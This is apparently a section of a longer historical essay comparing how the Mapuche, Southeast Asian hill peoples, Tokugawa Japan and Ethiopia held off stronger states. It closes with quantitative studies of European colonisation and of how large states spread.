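Pedro de Valdivia founded Santiago in 1541 and then pushed south, setting up towns where settlers made local people dig for gold. In December 1553 the Mapuche captured and killed him. The Spaniards held on to most of the south, and the war went on for another 45 years. On 23 December 1598, about 600 warriors led by Pelantaru surprised the governor, Martín García Óñez de Loyola, at Curalaba. He had 50 Spaniards and 300 Indigenous auxiliaries with him, and only two of the Spaniards survived. A general rising followed. By 1604 the colony had lost all seven of its main towns south of the Biobío, more than half of its settlements.

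Spain answered with a standing army of about 1,500 men, unusual in the Americas, and paid for it with silver from Peru. The army held the river but could not retake the land beyond it. In 1641, when the king also needed troops to fight a revolt in Catalonia, the two sides met at Quilín. Mapuche leaders swore allegiance to the Crown and promised to support it against foreign enemies. In return, the Crown accepted a permanent boundary and exempted them from tribute. Philip IV approved the agreement in 1643.

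Historians disagree about what the treaty meant. *Americas Quarterly* describes it as formal recognition of an independent people. The Chilean historian Sergio Villalobos disputes this in *New Fantasies and Mistakes in the History of the Araucanía*, and treats such assemblies as surrenders by leaders who had already lost. Schulz (2019), in *Territorial sovereignty and the end of inter-cultural diplomacy along the "Southern frontier"*, points out that the text calls the Mapuche leaders vassals, an odd word for the heads of a sovereign state. He also thinks it is a mistake to look for modern sovereignty in a seventeenth-century treaty. European kings of the time often had vassals who ran their own affairs, and the Mapuche leaders were vassals of this kind. In practice, Spain did not tax or administer the country south of the river.

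The peace was poor at first. Spanish law allowed soldiers to enslave Mapuche captured in war, and many soldiers made money by selling them. In 1655 the Mapuche rose again, freed large numbers of slaves and ravaged Spanish farms as far north as the Maule river. The fighting lasted ten years. Relations were calmer in the eighteenth century, although raids never quite stopped.

### Why Spain stopped at the river

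Spain had conquered much larger societies with fewer men in Mexico and Peru, where the invaders could seize a capital or a ruler and then take over a working system of taxes and labour. The Mapuche had no such capital, ruler or system. Authority belonged to the heads of kin groups, and war leaders held power only for a campaign. If a Spanish column defeated one group or signed a peace with it, the people in the next valley were still at war. The column could burn houses and crops in summer, but then had to go home before the winter rains or build a fort and feed the garrison.

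The Mapuche also removed one of the invaders' main advantages by adopting the horse. Within a few decades of Valdivia's arrival they had their own cavalry, which they later used to raid and trade across the Andes. They took up wheat and sheep too. They made much less use of guns, probably because muskets need powder, which they would have had to buy or capture from their enemies, while horses breed on grass. As late as 1869 most of their fighters still carried spears, slings and bolas (weighted cords thrown to entangle a target). So the Mapuche imitated the stronger side, as Schmookler would expect, but they kept their self-government for more than two centuries without copying very much.

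Conquest offered the Crown little in return. Once the southern gold diggings were gone, the empire's wealth came from silver mines far to the north, and the frontier army used up some of that silver every year. Officers, however, could profit from slave-raiding, which gave them a private reason to continue a war that was losing the Crown money. The Crown removed one obstacle to peace when it banned the practice in the 1670s.

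Peace became profitable to both sides. The Pehuenche, a mountain people closely tied to the Mapuche, controlled the Andean passes and the salt trade. Livestock and salt from Indigenous country supplied the silver mines of northern Chile and what is now Bolivia. Spain also worried that a European rival might find allies on the coast, and a Dutch expedition did occupy Valdivia in 1643. The assemblies, called *parlamentos*, therefore continued for more than 150 years after Quilín. The Crown paid for the feasts, and the largest assemblies drew thousands of people. In 1774 the two sides agreed that the Mapuche would keep resident ambassadors in Santiago.

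These dealings changed the Mapuche even though nobody conquered them. Schulz describes a shift from subsistence farming to livestock, textiles and salt, and from loose, temporary leadership to a smaller number of permanent chiefs who spoke for larger territories. Spanish officials preferred to negotiate with these chiefs, who grew rich from trade. In 1800 the Mapuche were still a low-technology society compared with Spain, but they had become easier for outsiders to bargain with, bribe or divide.

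### From treaty to conquest

Chile won its independence in 1818. Many Mapuche had fought for the royalists, partly because they trusted the king more than the settlers to respect their treaties. The new state was inconsistent about whether the Mapuche were part of Chile. A treaty of 1825 said that Chile stretched from the Atacama Desert to Chiloé, which included Mapuche land, but it also said that the Biobío, the northern edge of that land, divided Chile from its allies. In a constitutional debate in 1828, the deputy José Gaspar Marín asked what right Chile had to annex land beyond a boundary set by treaties between nations. He lost the argument, and the constitution did not mention Mapuche autonomy.

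For decades the government did little to enforce its claim, but by 1860 private settlers held most of the land between the Biobío and the Malleco, the next large river to the south, through purchase and fraud. Most Mapuche groups joined an uprising against the settlers in 1859. Colonel Cornelio Saavedra then proposed to move a line of forts southward from river to river and give or sell the land behind it to Chilean and European settlers. A council of generals advised against advancing, as Guevara (2003) recounts in *Ocupación de la Araucanía*, but Saavedra went ahead. The army established successive lines on the Malleco in 1868, the Traiguén in 1878 and the Cautín in 1881, according to *Organización sanitaria del Ejército del Sur en la ocupación de la Araucanía* (Flores and Fabregat, 2023).

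The Mapuche were divided in their response. Saavedra paid salaries to friendly chiefs, some groups declared themselves neutral, and others fought under a chief named Quilapán. In 1868 his side could still destroy a small detachment, killing 23 of 28 soldiers in one fight. The army then turned to burning houses and crops and driving off livestock. Famine and smallpox followed in the winter of 1869. Scattered settlements had denied the Spaniards a decisive target, but they gave less protection against troops who destroyed the food supply and had permanent forts close behind them.

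After a ten-year lull, Chile sent a much larger force south in early 1881. Mapuche chiefs asked the interior minister, who led one of the columns, to stop at the Cautín River, but he told them that Chile was occupying the whole territory. In November the Mapuche attacked forts and towns across the region but took only one town. On 1 January 1883 the army refounded Villarrica, one of the seven towns that Spain had lost almost three centuries earlier.

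The government confined the Mapuche to nearly 3,000 small reserves totaling about 500,000 hectares. Thousands had died from violence, hunger and disease. The 1907 census counted roughly 100,000 Mapuche, which makes it hard to believe some writers' claim that the population fell from half a million to 25,000. In 2024 about 1.6 million people in Chile identified as Mapuche. The Mapuche have survived as a people, but they lost their self-government in 1883.

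### Rifles, railways, wheat or the state

The dates suggest that industrial weapons and transport only partly explain the conquest. Chile's army reached the Malleco in 1868, before its cavalry had repeating rifles. The cavalry had them by 1871, when troopers with Spencer carbines beat off Quilapán's attack on the Malleco forts. A railway reached Angol, on the northern edge of Mapuche country, in the 1870s, and could bring men and supplies to the starting point of the 1881 campaign. But it went no further in time to matter much. Fuentes Hernández and Barría Catalán's *The republican occupation of La Frontera, Chile, 1883-1891* covers the southern railway and its great viaduct over the Malleco, which opened seven years after the fall of Villarrica. The railway was more useful to Chile for settling and keeping the region than for taking it.

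The telegraph's effect is harder to judge. It could have mattered most in November 1881, when one Mapuche group mistook the date and attacked two days early, which put every garrison on alert, though riders could also have carried that warning. The army also relied heavily on older tools. *Civilizing Nature with the Spade and the Rifle* (González Marilicán, 2020) studies its engineer battalion in a region of thick forest and wetland with no modern roads. Saavedra admitted in 1870 that the forest was seriously hampering his plans.

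Demand for land had grown before most of these technologies came into use. From 1848 the gold rushes in California and then Australia created markets for Chilean wheat, and farming stayed profitable after those markets faded. By the 1850s Araucanía, as Chileans called the Mapuche country, was the main place left for farms to expand. This made the land worth far more to outsiders than it had been in 1641.

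Schulz thinks the decisive change was a shift in political ideas that came even earlier. After the Napoleonic Wars, European governments came to believe that a legitimate state rules all the land inside its borders in the same way. Chile's leaders, who wanted foreign recognition, adopted this belief in the 1820s, when wheat exports were small and trade with the Mapuche was still useful. A self-governing people inside the country's claimed borders then looked like a defect. Schulz accepts that rifles and railways may explain how the settlers won, but denies that they explain why Chile thought it had to conquer anyone. His argument is persuasive on that point, but some forty years passed between the claim and the campaign. Rising land values and the growth of the Chilean state seem to best explain why Chile acted when it did.

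Technology probably mattered most for holding territory. The risings of 1598 and 1881 used much the same method, simultaneous attacks on isolated garrisons. The first drove the Spaniards out of the south within six years, but the second failed within days. By 1881 the garrisons had far better guns and the support of an army that had grown from about 2,500 men to tens of thousands during a war with Peru and Bolivia and had just captured Lima. Argentina was also conquering the plains across the Andes, so Mapuche fighters could no longer retreat over the passes and return with horses and cattle. Any one of these changes might not have been enough alone. The army did not wait for the railway, so I don't read the dates as evidence that the conquest depended on the railway.

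### Scott's account of the uplands

In mainland Southeast Asia, terrain did more to prevent conquest. The hills run from Vietnam's central highlands through Laos, northern Thailand, Burma and south-west China to north-east India. They cover about 2.5 million square kilometres and are home to perhaps 100 million people from minority groups. Van Schendel (2002) named the region Zomia and argued that scholars had overlooked it partly because it lacked strong centres of state formation.

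In *The Art of Not Being Governed*, the political scientist James C. Scott (2009) explained this absence of states by arguing that many hill people were descended from people who had left the valley kingdoms over some two thousand years to escape taxes, forced labour, conscription, slavery, war and epidemics. This contradicted the long-held lowland view that hill peoples were primitives whom civilisation had not yet reached.

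Scott's argument starts from the difficulty of moving food. A valley kingdom depended on rice and labour from the land around its court. Oxen hauling grain must eat, so beyond a certain distance they eat as much as they haul, and on steep tracks that distance is much shorter. A hill village could therefore be close to a capital and still out of its reach, especially when monsoon rain made the paths impassable. In *Stilled to silence at 500 metres*, Scott extends the point to swamps, mangrove coasts, deserts and river deltas, which have also sheltered people from states.

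Some crops are also harder to tax than others. Wet rice stands in open fields and ripens all at once, so a tax collector knows when to come and how much to expect. Cassava can stay in the ground for up to two years until the farmer needs it, and an army that wants it has to dig it up plot by plot. People who clear a new patch of forest every few years and plant a mixture of crops are harder still to tax. Scott also treats the hill peoples' small, egalitarian and easily divided groups as social and historical choices that helped them keep their distance from the valley states. He even suggests that some hill peoples gave up writing on purpose. Scott thinks a simple way of life can be a defence, whereas Henrich attributed the Tasmanians' simple toolkit to a shortage of people to learn from.

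Scott limits this argument to the period before about 1950. After the Second World War, governments had what he calls "distance-demolishing technologies", including all-weather roads, telephones, aircraft and helicopters. They also had new reasons to use them, because they wanted to control their borders, cut timber, mine minerals and settle lowland farmers in the hills. The hills still offered some refuge. Scott describes Karen villagers in Burma who hid from the army in small forest settlements, but they were fleeing for their lives and had little chance to govern themselves in peace.

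### What regional historians dispute

Victor Lieberman, a historian of Burma, reviewed the book in *A zone of refuge in Southeast Asia* (2010). He agreed that hill peoples had shaped their own societies, but found the evidence for mass flight thin and criticised Scott for not using Burmese-language sources. He also compared Zomia with the interior of Borneo, where people likewise cleared forest plots, lived in scattered groups and spoke many local languages, but had no powerful lowland state to flee from. Steep, forested land may therefore be enough to explain this way of life.

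Other scholars object that Scott separates hill and valley too sharply. Hill people sold forest goods to the lowlands, paid tribute when it suited them and supplied soldiers to valley rulers. Scott acknowledges much of this trade, but critics think his emphasis on escape gives too little attention to people who wanted closer ties. The uplands also had states, such as Nanzhao and Dali, which ruled from Yunnan between the eighth and thirteenth centuries. Scott can answer that these states stood on high plains where wet rice grows well, so altitude alone did not prevent states from forming. The region's boundaries are also unsettled, and Michaud considers several rival names for it in *Zomia and beyond*.

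These objections weaken Scott's claim about origins most. The king's officers faced the same climb whether a village's ancestors had fled a king or had always lived on the ridge. The evidence that hills were expensive to rule is much stronger than the evidence that hill societies were designed to avoid rule.

The date of 1950 also does not fit every upland area. In the 1720s and 1730s the Qing dynasty replaced many hereditary chiefs in Yunnan and Guizhou with its own officials, and fought bloody wars to do so. Britain forced its way into the Chin Hills of western Burma around 1890. Upland societies lost their protection at different times, depending on which state was nearby and how much it was willing to spend.

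### How protection by terrain expires

A state considering whether to annex difficult territory must weigh what it would gain against what it would take to conquer and hold it. Its inhabitants control only some of these factors. They can scatter, hide their food, breed horses or make a treaty more attractive than a war, but they cannot control the price of wheat in California or the invention of the helicopter. A society can therefore lose its protection without becoming weaker. Quilapán's spearmen would have been formidable opponents for the Spaniards of 1600, but they faced an army with repeating carbines.

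The loss can also be hard to foresee, because a frontier that has held for two hundred years looks permanent to people on both sides, and the changes that undermine it may happen far away. In 1881, Mapuche chiefs apparently expected the Chileans to call a parlamento before founding new towns, as officials had done for generations.

New technology can also help people resist the state. Cheap automatic weapons have made some hill country hard to invade again. The Wa, one of the peoples Scott discusses, have run their own territory on Burma's border with China since 1989. They have kept the central government out with an army of 20,000 or more, Chinese-made weapons and Chinese mobile phone networks.

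## Tokugawa Japan: a state that restricted guns and foreign contact

Japan's isolation depended on a strong central government, whereas the Mapuche and the hill peoples of Southeast Asia were hard to conquer partly because they had no central government for an invader to capture. From the 1630s to 1853 the Tokugawa shoguns, military rulers who governed in the emperor's name, kept out nearly all foreigners, forbade Japanese to travel overseas and controlled the making of guns. Japanese guns were about as good as European ones when this policy began, so the gap that later threatened Japan opened while it was in force.

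### From the first guns to the closing of the ports

In 1543 Portuguese travellers landed on Tanegashima, an island south of Kyushu, and its lord bought two of their matchlocks, guns in which a smouldering cord lights the powder. (Some historians think traders and pirates had already brought similar guns from Southeast Asia.) Japanese smiths were making copies within two years. Japan's regional lords, the daimyo, were fighting a long civil war, so they all had reason to want the new weapon.

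Guns spread quickly, although the most famous figures are uncertain. *A Giant Step Back* (Watt, 1979) gives one side 10,000 gunners at a battle in 1575, while the Nippon Foundation, a Japanese charity, describes 3,000 at Nagashino that year. The records of individual armies show the trend better. The Date family of northern Japan sent 100 gunners to Korea in 1592, in a force of about 250. In the campaign of 1600 it had 1,200 gunners, more than its spearmen and archers combined.

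In 1588 Toyotomi Hideyoshi, who was completing the unification of Japan, ordered villagers to hand in their weapons. After his death Tokugawa Ieyasu defeated the rival lords in 1600 and became shogun in 1603. Ieyasu wanted overseas trade, a merchant fleet and more mines, according to *Foreign Relations and the Decline of the Tokugawa* (2009), from *A History of the Japanese People*. Japanese ships carrying his licence traded as far as Siam, and in 1613 the lord of Sendai sent a Japanese-built ship across the Pacific to Mexico.

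His successors came to see foreign contact as a threat to their rule. Missionaries had made several hundred thousand converts, whose loyalty the shoguns doubted, and lords in the west could buy arms through foreign trade. The English gave up their trading post in 1623 because it lost money, and the shogunate expelled the Spanish in 1624. A memorandum of 1635, translated in *Voices of Early Modern Japan* (Vaporis, 2012), forbade Japanese ships and people to go abroad. The version of June 1636, reproduced in the University of Pittsburgh's *Sakoku Edict*, set the death penalty for Japanese living overseas who tried to return, and offered 200 or 300 pieces of silver to anyone who informed on a priest.

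In late 1637 villagers in Shimabara and Amakusa, many of them Christians, rose against their lords. *Early Modern Japanese Firepower* (Keith 2008) describes how both sides used guns freely in the siege that ended the rebellion. The shogunate needed about 120,000 men to win. It expelled the Portuguese in 1639. When the Portuguese colony of Macao sent envoys the next year to ask to resume trade, officials executed 61 of them. In 1641 the shogunate moved the Dutch, the only Europeans still allowed to trade, to Dejima, a small artificial island in Nagasaki harbour.

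### How one government enforced the restrictions

The daimyo still had their own lands, taxes and soldiers, so the shogunate's first concern was to stop them from fighting it or one another. From 1635 it made them spend alternate years in Edo, now Tokyo, and keep their wives and heirs there permanently as hostages. The journeys and the second household used up money that might have paid for a war. Guards on the roads to Edo searched for guns being brought into the city and for hostages trying to leave.

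The shogunate also restricted the supply of weapons. In 1607 it made Nagahama, an established gunsmithing centre, the only authorised source of guns and gunpowder. Smiths there could not travel to other provinces, share their methods, or sell a gun without first reporting to Edo. They later received a stipend whether or not they made guns, so that they would not need secret customers. The monopoly was never complete, because smiths in the port of Sakai continued to make guns and the lord of Sendai covertly sent craftsmen to learn the trade, then set up his own works. Japan's Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism (MLIT) says the Sendai works produced weapons until the nineteenth century. But the lords no longer had to match each neighbour's new weapons, because the shogunate acted within Japan as the higher authority that Schmookler's parable lacks and would punish any lord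 who started a war.

No such authority governed relations between Japan and other countries. Japan gave up its attempt at overseas conquest when its armies left Korea in 1598, and for two centuries nobody attacked it with a large force. An invader would have had to cross the sea and fight large, trained armies far from home. The Dutch earned more by buying Japanese silver and copper than they could have hoped to gain from a war. These conditions were as necessary as the edicts, and the shogunate controlled only some of them.

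Foreign trade continued through a few places, each under an authority that answered to the shogun. Dutch and Chinese merchants came to Nagasaki, which the shogunate ran directly. The lord of Tsushima, an island between Japan and Korea, handled Korean trade and diplomacy. The Satsuma domain, in southern Kyushu, had invaded the Ryukyu kingdom in 1609 and traded with China through it. In the north, the Matsumae family held the monopoly on trade with the Ainu, the Indigenous people of Hokkaido. Because of these contacts, many historians now avoid calling Japan a "closed country", and the Program for Teaching East Asia's *Closed Door* (2016) has American schoolchildren question the label. The Japanese word for it, *sakoku*, dates only from 1801, when a translator coined it while translating a Dutch text. "Closed" still fairly describes what most Japanese people experienced, since they could not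 leave and few ever met a foreigner.

### Whether Japan gave up the gun

Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, made the case famous with his book *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). According to the Nippon Foundation, he had learned as a soldier in the Korean War that a Japanese army with guns reached the Chinese border centuries earlier, and he wondered why the samurai of popular imagination carried only swords. Perrin argued that Japan made and used guns at least as well as any European country, then went back to swords, spears and bows for more than two hundred years. He attributed much of this to the samurai, the hereditary warrior class, who had trained with the sword since childhood and hated a weapon that let a peasant kill them after a few weeks' practice. The government's monopoly then cut gun production to very little.

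Perrin thought this proved that people can control technology, and he hoped it would encourage those trying to control nuclear weapons. Watt, reviewing Perrin's book when it came out, was not convinced that an episode from a long peace in a closed feudal country could prove so much.

Japanese historians had a more basic objection, that the guns had never gone away. Tamara Enomoto's *Giving Up the Gun?* (2018) presents their findings in English. In parts of the Kumamoto domain, villagers had 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641, so the number rose during the years when, according to Perrin, Japan was turning away from guns. In 1687 the villagers of the Matsumoto domain had over 1,000 guns, while its warriors had 200. On Shiiba mountain, 955 households had 436 guns in 1745. One estimate for the whole country is 150,000 to 200,000 guns, or about one for every 150 to 200 people in a population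 of around 30 million.

Hideyoshi's collection of 1588 had done little to change this. His order listed guns, but Enomoto explains that its real purpose was to stop villagers from wearing swords, so that anyone could tell a warrior from a farmer. Collectors in one province took 1,073 swords, 1,540 short swords and 160 spears, and recorded no guns. After the Shimabara rebellion, a lord confiscated 324 guns from surviving villagers, but his replacement gave them back in 1639.

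Farmers needed guns to scare or shoot the boar and deer that ate their crops, but they seldom used them against people. Under a 1610 order, any village that used weapons in a quarrel over land or water could be destroyed. Lords and villagers also reached an informal understanding that neither would shoot at the other. Protesters sometimes brought guns to demonstrations but fired them only as signals.

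The samurai kept their guns as well. *Tools and regalia* (Galindo García, 2026) argues that the same weapon became a farm tool for commoners and a mark of rank for warriors. Schools of marksmanship produced 72 manuals between 1608 and 1621. *Displaying authority* (Lauro, 2012) describes the use of guns in the shoguns' processions and ceremonies. This evidence is hard to reconcile with the idea that the samurai thought guns shameful.

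Perrin was therefore wrong about gun possession, but a narrower version of his claim is true. For more than two centuries after 1638, Japan had no large war in which armies used guns, and the guns hardly changed. By 1643 the Japanese knew of the flintlock, which makes its own spark and needs no burning cord. A Dutch captain presented one to the shogun in 1721, but nobody in Japan made them on any scale.

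Historians disagree about whether peace or policy caused this. Alexander Astroth emphasises policy. In a passage quoted in lupusyonderboy's blog post *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, he argues that once the daimyo could not get guns, the Tokugawa had no need to make any themselves. But Engelsberg Ideas' *Inventing the Samurai* notes that production of arms and armour as a whole fell after the Shimabara rebellion. Peace explains that better than a dislike of guns does, because warriors who gave up guns for swords should have kept swordsmiths busy.

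The output of Sakai's gunsmiths suggests that both peace and regulation mattered. They made about 290 guns a year in the 1620s, 3,883 in 1653, and 500 a year or fewer by about 1700. The peak came fifteen years after the last battle and more than forty years after the Nagahama monopoly began, so neither ended gun-making at once. Villagers wanted guns for hunting and protecting crops, and officials were starting to license those uses. The sharpest falls followed stricter rules on village guns in the later seventeenth century. Peace had removed the military market, and regulation then shrank the civilian one. The two causes were also connected, because the shogunate kept the peace partly by stopping the lords from arming.

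### Dutch books and the news from China

In the long run, the most useful import through Nagasaki was information. In 1720 the shogun Yoshimune relaxed the ban on Western books, provided they did not concern Christianity. A group of physicians watched a dissection in 1771, found that a Dutch anatomy book matched what they saw better than their Chinese texts did, and published a translation in 1774. Others took up astronomy, geography and gunnery, and the shogunate set up its own translation office in 1811. Around 1819 the gunsmith Kunitomo Ikkansai, whose family had kept its metalworking skills even as demand for its weapons shrank, built an air gun after studying a Dutch one. He later made reflecting telescopes.

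The Dutch also had to give the shogunate a regular report on world events, so its officials knew roughly what European states were doing. For a long time this knowledge had little effect on defence. In 1825, after repeated visits by British and Russian ships, the shogunate ordered coastal officials to fire on any Western vessel that approached. In 1837 they drove off the *Morrison*, an American merchant ship that was trying to return shipwrecked Japanese sailors.

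Britain used steamers and heavy guns to defeat China in the Opium War of 1839 to 1842. China was the largest state the Japanese knew and the one from which they had learned most. Britain took Hong Kong and forced China to open five ports. Dutch and Chinese merchants brought the news to Nagasaki while the war was still going on. In 1842 the shogunate withdrew its order to fire on foreign ships and told officials to give them fuel, water and food and send them away. It feared that firing on a British ship would give Britain an excuse to attack Japan as it had attacked China.

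The war also prompted some interest in Western weapons. Takashima Shūhan, a Nagasaki official who had studied Dutch gunnery, argued that China had lost because its guns were out of date. He demonstrated his own guns near Edo in 1841. A year later his rivals had him arrested, and he remained in custody until 1853. In 1844 the king of the Netherlands wrote to the shogun advising him to open the country, pointing out that steamships had brought distant nations closer together, but the shogunate politely declined.

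The shogunate was cautious partly because defending the coast properly would have meant letting the daimyo buy cannon and build warships, and the peace depended on preventing that. The shogunate was also short of money. A few daimyo went ahead anyway. The Saga domain, which helped guard Nagasaki, built a furnace in 1850 from the description in a Dutch book, and after several failures it was casting iron cannon before any American warship threatened Edo.

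### Perry's ships and the cost of two centuries

On 8 July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the United States Navy anchored four warships at the mouth of Edo Bay. Two of them were steamers, which could move against the wind. He delivered a letter asking for open ports and fair treatment of shipwrecked sailors, and said he would return for the answer.

Japan had no ships that could oppose Perry at sea. The shogunate had forbidden the lords to build large ships, and two hundred and forty years after the Sendai ship reached Mexico, Japanese vessels kept close to the coast. Unlike Tasmania, Japan had millions of people, and it lost its ocean-going ships by decree. The guns on shore were little help. Perrin compared Japanese 8-pounders with Perry's 64-pounders, though this comparison is second-hand and some Japanese batteries had bigger guns. A summary of Perrin's book, posted by arnisador on a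 martial-arts forum, repeats his story that American sailors joked about loading the Japanese cannon into their own. A hostile fleet could also have starved Edo without landing troops, because the city had about a million inhabitants and received much of its food by water.

Perry returned with more ships in early 1854, and the shogunate signed a treaty that opened two ports. Further treaties in 1858 let foreigners trade, exempted them from Japanese courts and fixed Japan's tariffs at low rates. The shogunate had already lifted its ban on large ships, and the domains hurried to improve their weapons.

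Rearmament destroyed the shogunate, much as its officials had feared. The domains of Satsuma and Chōshū fought Western fleets in 1863 and 1864, fared worse, and bought modern rifles. Chōshū beat the shogun's army in 1866, and in January 1868 the two domains and their allies took power in the name of the emperor Meiji. The new government abolished the domains in 1871, opened a railway from Tokyo to Yokohama in 1872 and introduced conscription in 1873.

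Japan could copy foreign technology this quickly because it came out of isolation with a large population, an administration that could collect taxes, a busy national market, skilled metalworkers and many people who could read. It also had scholars who already knew Dutch and could go on to learn English or French. Japan had more warning than the Moriori, who learned what muskets could do when men carrying them came ashore. Eleven years passed between China's defeat and Perry's arrival, and fifteen more before Japan's old government fell. Japan was also lucky that no Western power seriously tried to conquer it. Britain cared more about China and India, and the United States was soon fighting a civil war.

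Japan's large population also protected it from the kind of collapse that followed contact in Tasmania, because smallpox and measles had already circulated in Japan for centuries. Cholera arrived with foreign ships in 1858 and killed tens of thousands, but that was a small fraction of the population.

The policy lasted about 215 years, from the expulsion of the Portuguese to the treaty of 1854. Nobody made a determined attack on it until the end, so its length is little evidence of how well it would have withstood one. By then Japan had become easier to reach, and foreigners had more reason to go there. Steamships needed coaling stations, American whalers were working the waters off Japan, and California's new ports were well placed for trade with China.

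After 1853, Japan gave up its low technology but persisted in the other two senses. Its people survived and kept governing themselves, though under a different regime and with restrictions. Foreigners remained exempt from Japanese courts until 1899, and Japan did not regain full control of its tariffs until 1911. Some of this success harmed Japan's weaker neighbours. The new government took over Ainu land in Hokkaido from 1869, used gunboats to force a treaty on Korea in 1876, and annexed the Ryukyu kingdom in 1879.

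## What comparisons across many societies show

Historians know a lot about the Mapuche and Tokugawa Japan partly because both held out for so long. Most weaker societies left much less behind. Before Rome expanded, people in Italy spoke a dozen or more languages, including Etruscan, Oscan and Venetic. By the second century CE nearly all of them had switched to Latin, and many are now known only from a name, some graves and a few inscriptions. Famous survivors therefore make persistence look more likely than it is. The historical record can also make it look less likely, because chroniclers remember a catastrophe like Tasmania's but seldom mention two peoples who traded furs for grain and otherwise left each other alone.

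A fairer test is to list many societies before looking at what became of them. Economists have done this for European colonisation, and researchers working with Peter Turchin, who applies mathematical models to history, have done it for the growth of large states.

### Which countries Europeans colonised

*Who was colonized and when?* (Ertan, Fiszbein and Putterman, 2016) examines why Western European powers colonised some countries early, some late and some never. An earlier version, *Determinants and Economic Consequences of Colonization* (Ertan, Putterman and Fiszbein, 2012), describes the sample in detail. The sample covers 111 present-day countries outside Europe, with about 95 percent of the non-European population. Western Europeans colonised 92 of these countries at some time between 1463 and 1937 and never colonised the other 19.

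The paper uses three measures of early development: how long ago people in each place came to rely on farming, how long and how fully local states ruled it between 1 and 1500 CE, and which technologies people used there in 1500, including writing, ploughs, firearms and steel. It also records each place's latitude, how well malaria thrives there, and its distance from a port in north-western France along sea routes that predate the Suez and Panama canals. Any remaining overland distance for Europeans is recorded separately.

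| Average for each group | Colonised before 1842 | Colonised in 1842 or later | Never colonised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology in 1500 (0 to 1) | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| State history to 1500 (0 to 1) | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Years since the start of farming | 3,053 | 4,092 | 6,964 |

(The dividing line is Britain's takeover of Hong Kong. These averages count 18 never-colonised countries, one fewer than the main sample.)

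The pattern remains after accounting for geography and disease. In the 2012 estimates, each additional thousand years of farming lowers the odds of colonisation by about 30 percent. Among the countries that Europeans colonised, those with a technology score one standard deviation (0.27) higher tended to be colonised about sixty years later.

Distance from Europe also protected countries. Distance over land deterred colonisers 11 to 16 times as much as the same distance by sea, which is close to some estimates of how much more land transport cost than sea transport before railways. Malaria delayed colonisation but had no clear effect on whether it eventually happened.

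It is harder to say whether development or location mattered more. On a scale where 1 would be a perfect prediction of which countries Europeans colonised, all the factors together score 0.56, location and disease alone score 0.51, and early development alone scores 0.25. The development measures therefore add little once location and disease are known, although they add more to predictions of when colonisation happened. However, Ertan and colleagues report in the 2016 version that the effects of distance, disease and latitude depend more on which countries are in the sample than the effect of early development does. *Land productivity and colonization*, a follow-up covering 136 present-day countries, adds land productivity to the list of causes, which fits Schmookler's assumption that a conqueror needs something worth taking.

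Of the 19 countries that escaped, Russia ruled seven: Armenia, Azerbaijan, Georgia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan. Japan colonised Korea and Taiwan, the Qing dynasty ruled Mongolia, and settlers from the United States governed Liberia's Indigenous peoples. That leaves Afghanistan, China, Iran, Japan, Nepal, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey. Even some of these eight lost part of their self-government. For example, Britain controlled Afghanistan's foreign relations from 1879 to 1919, and foreign powers ran districts of Chinese ports under their own laws.

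The study supports Schmookler's claim that powerful societies are better able to avoid conquest than weak ones. But most of the countries that escaped conquest were old farming societies with states and armies, so their survival gives little reason to expect that a people without either would survive.

### Ethiopia at Adwa

Ethiopia escaped the nineteenth-century partition of Africa with hardly any industry. In 1889 its emperor, Menelik II, signed a treaty with Italy. The Italian text required him to deal with other powers through Italy, while the Amharic text only allowed him to. Menelik renounced the treaty in 1893, and Italian forces later advanced into northern Ethiopia from their colony of Eritrea.

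On the night before 1 March 1896, General Oreste Baratieri sent about 17,000 Italian and Eritrean troops towards Adwa in separate columns. The columns had poor maps and lost touch with one another in the mountains. In the morning they met an Ethiopian army of roughly 100,000, which killed about 6,000 of the troops and captured some 3,000. In October Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence but kept Eritrea.

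Most of Menelik's soldiers had firearms, many of them modern rifles, and he also had several dozen cannon. Ethiopian workshops had made almost none of these weapons. Menelik had bought many through French traders on the Red Sea coast, and Italy had supplied thousands of rifles while it still hoped to control him. Adwa is therefore poor evidence that a low-technology society can beat a high-technology one, because the soldiers' rifles were much less unequal than the two countries' very unequal economies.

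A country could therefore buy industrial goods without building factories, as long as it had something to sell and rival powers were willing to supply it. It also needed a government able to gather and feed 100,000 men. Ethiopia had a long history of states, writing and plough farming, so it fits the pattern in the colonisation data better than one would expect from its lack of industry.

Imported weapons strengthen a society only while they remain competitive. Italy invaded Ethiopia again in October 1935 with aircraft and mustard gas, and took the capital the following May. Ertan and colleagues count Ethiopia as colonised because of the five-year occupation that followed, but their results change little if they treat it as never colonised. Menelik had earlier used his firearms against weaker neighbours, as the Māori had in the Chathams. In 1897 his army conquered Kaffa, a kingdom to the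 south-west with far fewer guns.

### How large states spread

By the time the colonisation data begin, large states already ruled much of Eurasia. *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies* (Turchin, Currie and colleagues, 2013) uses a computer model to explain where such states arose. The model divides Africa and Eurasia into squares, and each farming square starts as a separate community. Communities fight their neighbours, and the winners annex the losers. Large states need institutions that help strangers cooperate, but these take resources to maintain, so communities tend to lose them unless war is intense enough to make them an advantage. Horse-based military technology spreads from the Eurasian steppe and makes war more intense wherever it arrives, while high ground helps defenders.

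NIMBioS, a mathematical biology institute involved in the work, compared the model's results with historical maps from 1500 BCE to 1500 CE. The model accounted for two-thirds of the variation in where large societies arose, but 16 percent when the researchers left out the spread of military technology. *Duration of agriculture and distance from the steppe* (Currie, Turchin and colleagues, 2020), a later statistical test, also found that a long history of farming and closeness to the steppe predict large societies.

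These results show that a few simple rules can reproduce much of the map, though other rules might too. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* (Bennett, 2022) simulated agrarian states and steppe confederations over the same three thousand years. To match the historical record, Bennett had to include particular advances in farming and warfare in particular regions. A society's prospects may therefore depend partly on which of its neighbours happens to make such an advance first.

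In *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*, Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022) tested explanations for social complexity using Seshat, a databank that covers over 400 past polities (independent political units) from 30 sampling locations. They tried more than 100,000 combinations of 17 possible causes, including class conflict and the need for public works. The best-supported combination was more productive farming and new military technology, above all iron weapons and cavalry in the first millennium BCE.

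Farming matters partly because it gives states larger populations. *Spread of the cycles* cites an estimate that farming regions under states had three times the population density of farming regions without them. Even with the same weapons, a stateless village next to such a state would be outnumbered.

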